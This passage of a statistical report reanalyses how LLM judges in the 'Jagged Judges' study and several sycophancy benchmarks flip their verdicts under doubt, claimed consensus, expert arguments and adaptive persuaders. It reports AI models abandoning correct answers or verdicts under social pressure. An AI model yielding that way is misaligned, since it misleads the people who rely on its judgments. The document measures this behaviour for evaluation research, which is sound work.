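A judge's six flip rates, from L1 to L6, form its profile. Zhao and colleagues correlated each judge's profiles between pairs of datasets. For seven of the nine judges, the median correlation was at least 0.84. Grok-4.1 Reasoning had the highest median, 0.97. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, 0.63, and its correlation for one pair of datasets was −0.09. They conclude that the profile is a "model-specific fingerprint", although the rates change from one dataset to another.

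However, a correlation of 0.84 could arise without anything distinctive about the judge, because a profile has only six points and some challenges are stronger for nearly every judge. If L6 always had the highest rate and the other five levels fell in random order, two profiles would have an expected rank correlation of 0.43. If L6, L4 and L5 always took the top three places in that order and only L1 to L3 were random, the expected correlation would be 0.89. The task averages follow that top-three order on 12 of the 14 tasks.

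Comparisons between judges suggest the same conclusion. Grok-4.1 Reasoning's profile correlates at 0.86 with GPT-5.2's and at 0.84 with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the two Claude models correlate at 0.80 and the two Gemini models at only 0.32. A fingerprint should resemble the same judge's other profiles more than it resembles other judges' profiles. To test this, researchers could subtract the nine-judge average at each level on each dataset and correlate the remainders. They could also check whether a profile's closest match on another dataset belongs to the same judge, which would happen one time in nine by chance.

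Lukassen and colleagues also found that the test mattered more than the model in their study of typed decision models. The choice of test explained 25% of the variation in how far a probability moved, while the choice of model explained 1.4%. But five of their eight models came from the Qwen family, so models in a more varied set might differ more.

The ranking of judges seems to carry over between datasets better than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they call it dataset-specific. The retention rates they report, averaged over L1 to L6, give a positive rank correlation for every pair of binary tasks, from 0.38 for ToxiGen and MAGE to 0.88 for refusal and MAGE, with a median of 0.63. Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models are among the four most stable judges on all seven binary tasks.

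The rest of the ranking is much less consistent across datasets. GPT-5.4 ranks fourth on HH-RLHF and last on AEGIS, and the ordinary Grok-4.1 ranks third on MAGE and last on ToxiGen. Flip rates vary even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 71% of its binary verdicts on ToxiGen and 13% on hedging. So a test on one dataset may identify some of the steadier judges, but it cannot predict how often a judge will flip on another. Accuracy rankings also vary, and Yang and colleagues found no judge that was the most accurate on all four of their datasets.

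### What jaggedness measures

Zhao and colleagues call a judge jagged if its flip rate varies a lot between datasets, and they measure jaggedness as the standard deviation of those rates. From L1 to L5, judges with a higher average flip rate were also more jagged. At L6 the relationship reversed (correlation −0.80), and the judges that flipped least often, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok-4.1 Reasoning, were the most jagged.

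Part of this pattern could arise because a flip rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A judge whose flip rate averages 2% or 98% has much less room to vary than one whose rate averages 50%. In this invented example, the odds of a flip, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 7.4 times as high on dataset B as on dataset A for every judge.

| Invented judge | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
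| Steady | 5% | 27% | 16% | 11 points |
| Middling | 27% | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Easily moved | 73% | 95% | 84% | 11 points |

The spread rises with the mean up to 50% and then falls, even though the datasets differ in the same way for all three judges. Most task averages at L1 to L5 are below 50%, and all those at L6 are above 60%, so a reversal is roughly what we would expect. Sampling error adds to the effect because it is also largest at 50%.

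A fairer comparison would convert each rate to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before calculating the spread. On that scale, the three invented judges are equally jagged. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, a paper on measuring variation in ecology, offers another correction, which divides the variance by the mean's distance from each bound. For a flip rate with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, that is

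$$\delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The published retention rates allow a rough log-odds check. Each judge has one rate per task, averaged over all six levels.

| Judge | Mean flip rate | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 11 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 10 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 8 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 13 | 0.64 |
| Grok-4.1 | 35% | 10 | 0.46 |
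| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 17 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 18 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 23 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 22 | 1.19 |

The correlation between judges' mean flip rates and their spread across tasks falls only from about 0.9 in percentage points to about 0.8 in log-odds. The link between flipping often and flipping unevenly is therefore not just an effect of the bounds at 0% and 100%. It comes mostly from GPT-5 and the two Claude models. These averages combine all six levels, so they can't be used to test the reversal at L6, where the upper bound should matter most. That test would require each judge's L6 flip rate on every task.

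## Do the three kinds of test agree?

The three kinds of test agree fairly well about which items are fragile, less well about which tasks, and hardly at all about which judges. Verdicts on items that change when the judgment is repeated are more likely than others to flip under pressure. But among the nine judges in *Jagged Judges*, those with the steadiest verdicts on the mechanical tests tended to change their verdicts more often when challenged.

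Both can be true because items and judges differ in different ways. Items differ in how narrowly the verdict beats the alternative, and a narrow lead makes the verdict more likely to change both at random and in response to an objection. Judges differ in how much their verdicts vary at random and in how strongly they react to a challenge, and a judge can vary a lot at random but react weakly to challenges, or the reverse. This invented example has two judges and three items.

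| | Item X, lead of 1 | Item Y, lead of 3 | Item Z, lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: repetition moves it by 2, a challenge by 2 | Flips in both tests | Holds in both | Holds in both |
| Judge B: repetition moves it by 0.5, a challenge by 4 | Flips only when challenged | Flips only when challenged | Holds in both |

Item X has the most flips in both tests. But Judge A looks less stable than Judge B in the repetition test (one flip versus none) and more stable in the challenge test (one flip versus two).

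Two tests can also rank items in the same order of fragility and still produce very different flip rates. The judges in Dutta and Moharir's study changed 1% of their verdicts on repetition and 49% under constant opposition, but the same items could have been the most fragile in both tests.

### Which items flip

Zhao and colleagues calculated each item's flip rate at each level of challenge and then correlated the rates between levels. Items that flipped often at L2 (a user's counterargument) also tended to flip often at L3 (an expert with an argument), with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation between L1 (doubt) and L4 (three reviewers with arguments) was only 0.36. Correlations between L6 (an adaptive persuader) and the other levels ranged from 0.33 to 0.40.

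As a rough guide, two tests with a correlation of 0.69 put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 75% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, they do so about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests.

These correlations combine six datasets and both grading scales. If items from all tasks were pooled, part of the agreement would come from tasks such as MAGE, where judgments flip often at nearly every level, and not from differences between items within a task.

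Zhao and colleagues also checked how well three measurements made without pressure predict an item's flip rate. One is jury majority strength, the size of the majority among the nine judges' baseline verdicts. The other two are mechanical tests, repetition and the argument swap. The table gives the average absolute correlation at each level.

| Challenge | Jury majority strength | Repetition | Order of arguments |
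|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| L2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| L3 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| L4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| L5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| L6 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Average of the six | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Ignoring the signs of correlations when averaging them inflates the result a little, because chance correlations in opposite directions no longer cancel out. With 100 items, two unrelated measurements would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.08. The figures for the mechanical tests are far above that, so the agreement is real but moderate.

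The two mechanical columns, repetition and order, leave out WildGuard. Zhao and colleagues say they did not measure either on that task, but their results by task include both rates for it. The omission does not explain the jury's lead, because the jury still averages 0.58 on the remaining tasks.

The most likely common cause is that the judge only slightly favoured its original verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that their typed decision models mostly flipped verdicts they were unsure of, and that LLM judges also tended to fail on the same prompts. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models answering questions followed a user's suggestion more often when their original answer had been wrong, and attributes this to a lack of confidence.

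### How noise lowers a correlation

Two tests can respond to exactly the same weakness and still have a modest correlation if each measures it imprecisely. An item's flip rate comes from only nine judges, and another nine might have given a different rate. The reliability of a test is the correlation between its results and those of an equally good second run on the same items. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two tests whose errors are unrelated, then approximately

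$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation between two challenges is 0.8 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44. With the same reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as only about 0.55.

Zhao and colleagues do not report the reliabilities needed to properly correct the 0.36 correlation between L1 and L4 for noise. But L2 and L3 correlate at 0.69, and a true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the geometric mean of their reliabilities, √(*R*₂*R*₃), must be at least 0.69. If L1 and L4 were as reliable as L2 and L3, their true correlation would be at most 0.36/0.69, or 0.52. Noise alone would then not explain why L1 and L4 pick out different items.

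That conclusion depends on whether L1 is as reliable as the others, which is doubtful on the first turn. A single expression of doubt flipped only 0.5% of Likert verdicts, so nearly every item is tied at zero.

Shared errors can also raise the correlation between two tests. Every test in *Jagged Judges* compares later verdicts with the same baseline. If a judge would call a post harmful only three times out of ten, but happened to do so at baseline, most later verdicts will differ from the baseline and the item will look fragile in every test. Zhao and colleagues could check both effects by splitting the nine judges into two groups and correlating the groups' item flip rates, first for the same challenge and then for different ones.

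### What a split jury predicts

Of the three measurements, jury majority strength was the best predictor at every level. On a binary scale, it runs from 5, when the judges split five to four, to 9, when they are unanimous. It takes nine requests, one to each of nine models, while testing repetition on a single judge takes ten. A developer with access to only one model cannot use it, so Zhao and colleagues suggest the mechanical tests as a fallback.

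The correlation was negative in all 84 combinations of task and level, meaning that items with larger majorities flipped less often. Each task's six correlations use the same items and baseline verdicts, so they are weaker evidence than 84 independent results would be. Their strength also varied widely, reaching −0.86 on the Likert version of ToxiGen at L3 but only −0.39 to −0.46 on the binary version of the political hedging task. On the Likert version of hedging, the correlation was −0.01 at L6, so the jury's split did not help predict which verdicts the adaptive persuaders would overturn.

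Zhao and colleagues suggest that a split jury marks a contested item, one for which even a trustworthy label may be hard to assign. Another possible explanation, which they do not test, is that judges in the minority flip more often because they receive arguments for the majority's view, since each challenge opposes the verdict of the judge that receives it. Suppose that judges in the majority flip 10% of the time on every item and judges in the minority flip 50% of the time. A unanimous item would then have a flip rate of 10%, and an item with a five-to-four split would have a rate of (5 × 10% + 4 × 50%)/9, or about 28%. The correlation would appear even though judges in the majority were equally likely to flip on both items.

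Comparing the flip rates of majority and minority judges on the same items would distinguish between the two explanations and help a developer decide which items a human should review. If all judges tend to change their verdicts on contested items, those items need human review whichever verdict the developer's own judge gave. If only minority judges do, it may be enough to review the items where the developer's judge disagrees with the panel.

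A correlation of 0.59 also leaves about two thirds of the variation in the items' ranks unexplained, so some items with unanimous verdicts will flip. Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that judges trained on similar data can agree for the same wrong reason. They therefore combine the panel's uncertainty with two other signals: a mismatch between a judge's confidence and what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers or altering the rubric.

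Ba and colleagues use this combined score to predict wrong majority verdicts rather than flips. On items from Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. Among the half of the items that the score rated safest, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler methods. On MMLU, the error rates for the safest half were 6.2% with the score and 7.9% with the best simpler method. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes may therefore help predict errors better than a vote count alone, though these gains come from all the score's signals together.

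### Which tasks flip

The published rates in *Jagged Judges* allow the same question to be asked about tasks. The correlations below were calculated from those rates for this report, and Zhao and colleagues do not report them. The calculation averages each task's three mechanical flip rates (repetition, random string and argument order), ranks the tasks by that average, and compares this ranking with the one at each level of pressure.

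| Challenge | All 14 tasks | 7 binary tasks | 7 Likert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, doubt | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| L2, counterargument | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| L3, expert | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| L4, consensus | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| L5, rotation | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| L6, adaptive persuader | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Across the 14 tasks, mechanical instability correlates strongly with instability under doubt, but only weakly with flips under the claimed consensus or the adaptive persuader. This makes sense if "Are you sure?" mostly flips verdicts that were already close to changing. The effect of an argument should depend more on how much someone can plausibly say for the other side.

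The clearest exception is political hedging on the binary scale. No mechanical test flipped more than 0.3% of the verdicts on this task, but L4 flipped 54.0%. Leaving the task out raises the L4 correlation from 0.24 to 0.38.

The wording of the rubric may be responsible. Under the rubric, a reply is "hedged" if it contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or qualifying caveats, and "not hedged" if it takes a clear position without *significant* hedging. A direct reply with one small caveat arguably fits both descriptions. A judge could apply the same reading every time it sees the request, then accept the other when someone points to the caveat. About 90% of the flips under L4 went towards "hedged", which fits this explanation. The wording cannot be the only cause, though, because the judges responded very differently. Averaged over the six levels, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its verdicts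 on this task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 13%.

Combining the two grading scales distorts some of the results across all 14 tasks. Mechanical flip rates average 6.5% on the binary tasks and 3.3% on the Likert tasks, and L2 and L3 also flip far more binary verdicts. This shared difference between scales makes the rankings look more alike than they are within either scale. L4 flips nearly as many Likert verdicts as binary ones, so combining the scales instead hides a correlation of 0.93 among the Likert tasks.

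With only seven tasks, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Among the within-scale correlations, only those for L1 on the binary tasks and L4 on the Likert tasks reach that threshold. Fourteen tasks are still few, particularly as they come from only six datasets. L1 is the only level that correlates strongly with mechanical instability on both scales, so only its agreement looks dependable.

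### Which judges flip

The next table ranks the nine judges by average mechanical flip rate and, for comparison, shows each judge's average flip rate over L1 to L6 and all 14 tasks.

| Judge | Reasoning | Mechanical tests | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 1.8% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 3.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 3.5% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | off | 4.0% | 35% |
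| GPT-5 | off | 4.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 5.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 6.4% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | on | 7.2% | 20% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | on | 9.6% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that mechanically unstable judges are not necessarily unstable under pressure. The table suggests that they tend to be more stable under pressure, since the rank correlation between its last two columns is −0.78 (again calculated here from the published rates). Taken at face value, this means that a developer who chose the judge with the most repeatable verdicts would tend to get one that yields to pressure more often.

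Whether a judge reasoned before answering could explain most of the negative correlation. The three judges that did had the highest mechanical flip rates and the lowest flip rates under pressure. Even if the order among those three and among the other six were random, the expected correlation over all nine judges would still be −0.68.

Among the six judges without reasoning, the correlation is −0.26, but with so few judges it would need to be beyond about −0.89 to rule out chance. Removing GPT-5.2 alone changes it to +0.30. The data therefore do not show whether the two kinds of stability are related once reasoning is held constant.

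The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 flipped more often than the ordinary one on the mechanical tests and less often under pressure. Reasoning plausibly has both effects, because it gives small numerical differences more room to grow but may also help a judge see that an objection adds nothing. Studies of models in conversation also found that reasoning helps under pressure. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models and found that reasoning models generally held their position better, though they often failed when they focused on logical exposition and neglected the user's underlying beliefs. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* reports that reasoning protected models against a user's suggestions, especially when their original answer was correct.

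The company that makes each judge could also explain the difference, since two of the three reasoning judges come from Google. Running all nine judges with reasoning on and then off, where the provider allows it, would show how much each factor contributes.

The correlation also depends on which judges are tested. All nine were frontier models, whose mechanical flip rates span a narrow range. Small models often do badly on both kinds of test, as Llama 3 8B did after an order swap and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B did after a single argument. Adding several such models could easily make the correlation positive, even with the original nine judges' results unchanged.

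### Should tests that share arguments agree?

Convergent validity means different tests of the same property give similar results. Researchers usually check it together with discriminant validity, which means tests of different properties agree less. If mechanical, conformity and persuasion tests measure three separate weaknesses, two persuasion tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a mechanical test.

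The item correlations in *Jagged Judges* do not show that pattern. L2 and L6 both use arguments to try to change the judge's verdict, but L6's correlation with L2 is no higher than 0.40, while its correlation with repetition is 0.44. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues may have combined the tasks differently in the two calculations, and L6 also mixes argument with other tactics. Still, whether a prepared argument flips an item's verdict seems to predict the L6 result no better than whether the verdict changes on repetition.

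L2 and L3 draw on the same prepared arguments, so the 0.69 correlation between them is weaker support for convergent validity than it appears. If an argument identifies a real weakness in a verdict, the verdict will tend to flip whether the argument comes from a user or an expert. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the same arguments flip the same verdicts in both tests. L4 presents three arguments from the models that wrote those for L2 and L3, so it should also agree with both tests, and more closely than L1 does, because L1 contains no argument.

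The rankings of tasks allow a partial check. These correlations are also new arithmetic on the published flip rates.

| Pair of challenges | Do both use the prepared arguments? | 7 binary tasks | 7 Likert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 and L3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| L2 and L4 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| L3 and L4 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| L1 and L4 | No | 0.29 | 0.89 |

As expected, L2 and L3 rank the binary tasks identically, and L4 ranks them much more like L2 and L3 than like L1. However, L4 ranks the Likert tasks more like L1, even though the two share no arguments. With so few tasks, one of these patterns may be due to chance, but the Likert result is a reason not to assume that L4 is simply a stronger version of L2.

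Checking whether the three kinds of test measure separate weaknesses would require at least two independent versions of each. For persuasion, different models could write two separate sets of arguments. For conformity, one version could express doubt and the other could report a consensus without giving any reasons. If the two versions of each kind agreed with each other more than with versions of the other kinds, the division would describe separate weaknesses of the judge. Otherwise, it would describe only what the tester adds to the request.

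### What other benchmarks find

Evidence from tasks other than judging also suggests that resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor guide to resistance to another. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a 2026 study of legal question answering, tested models under pressure on 180 questions about US law. The models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of interactions. The model that best resisted claims of an attorney's authority still changed its answer on 70.7% of items when someone simply disagreed. In another comparison, a model that ranked second-safest on a score giving extra weight to authority kept its answers through a sequence of challenges on fewer than 7% of items. It abandoned most of the others before anyone mentioned a professional credential.

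The researchers describe vulnerability to other kinds of pressure as "orthogonal" to vulnerability to claims of professional authority, meaning that the two are unrelated. Their examples show that a model can do well on one test and badly on another, but a few examples cannot establish that the correlation across all models is zero. Two tests with a moderate positive correlation will also give very different results for some models. Testing only one kind of pressure is still risky, because a developer who had tested only authority would have picked an unsafe model.

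GPT-5 also had very different results on different tests. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false claim by a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 adopted the false answer in only 4% of cases, among the lowest rates of the 22 models, while Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did so in 94%. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 had the highest average flip rate of the nine judges. The tests differ in almost every respect, including the questions, the timing of the claim and the number of turns, so we can't tell which difference matters most. But GPT-5's low rate in *PARROT* would have been a bad reason to choose it as a judge that might face objections.

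Some disagreement between tests comes from their wording. Gupta and colleagues point out that each sycophancy benchmark fixes its own number of turns, type of objection and choice of whether to name an answer. In their results, naming an answer raised the follow rate far more for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen3-4B. A benchmark that names an answer could therefore rank the two models differently from one that doesn't, even if both are meant to measure the same tendency.

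Syco-bench compares four tests within a single benchmark. They measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusional statements. Its website describes the relationships between the four as "generally weak", and Celebi and colleagues put the correlations below 0.3. According to the website, this may be because the tests capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or because some of them don't match what people mean by the word.

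Measurement noise could also explain a low correlation between the tests. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests would have a good deal in common. If each had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be only about 0.33. Running every test again with new prompts would show which reliability figure is closer to the actual one.
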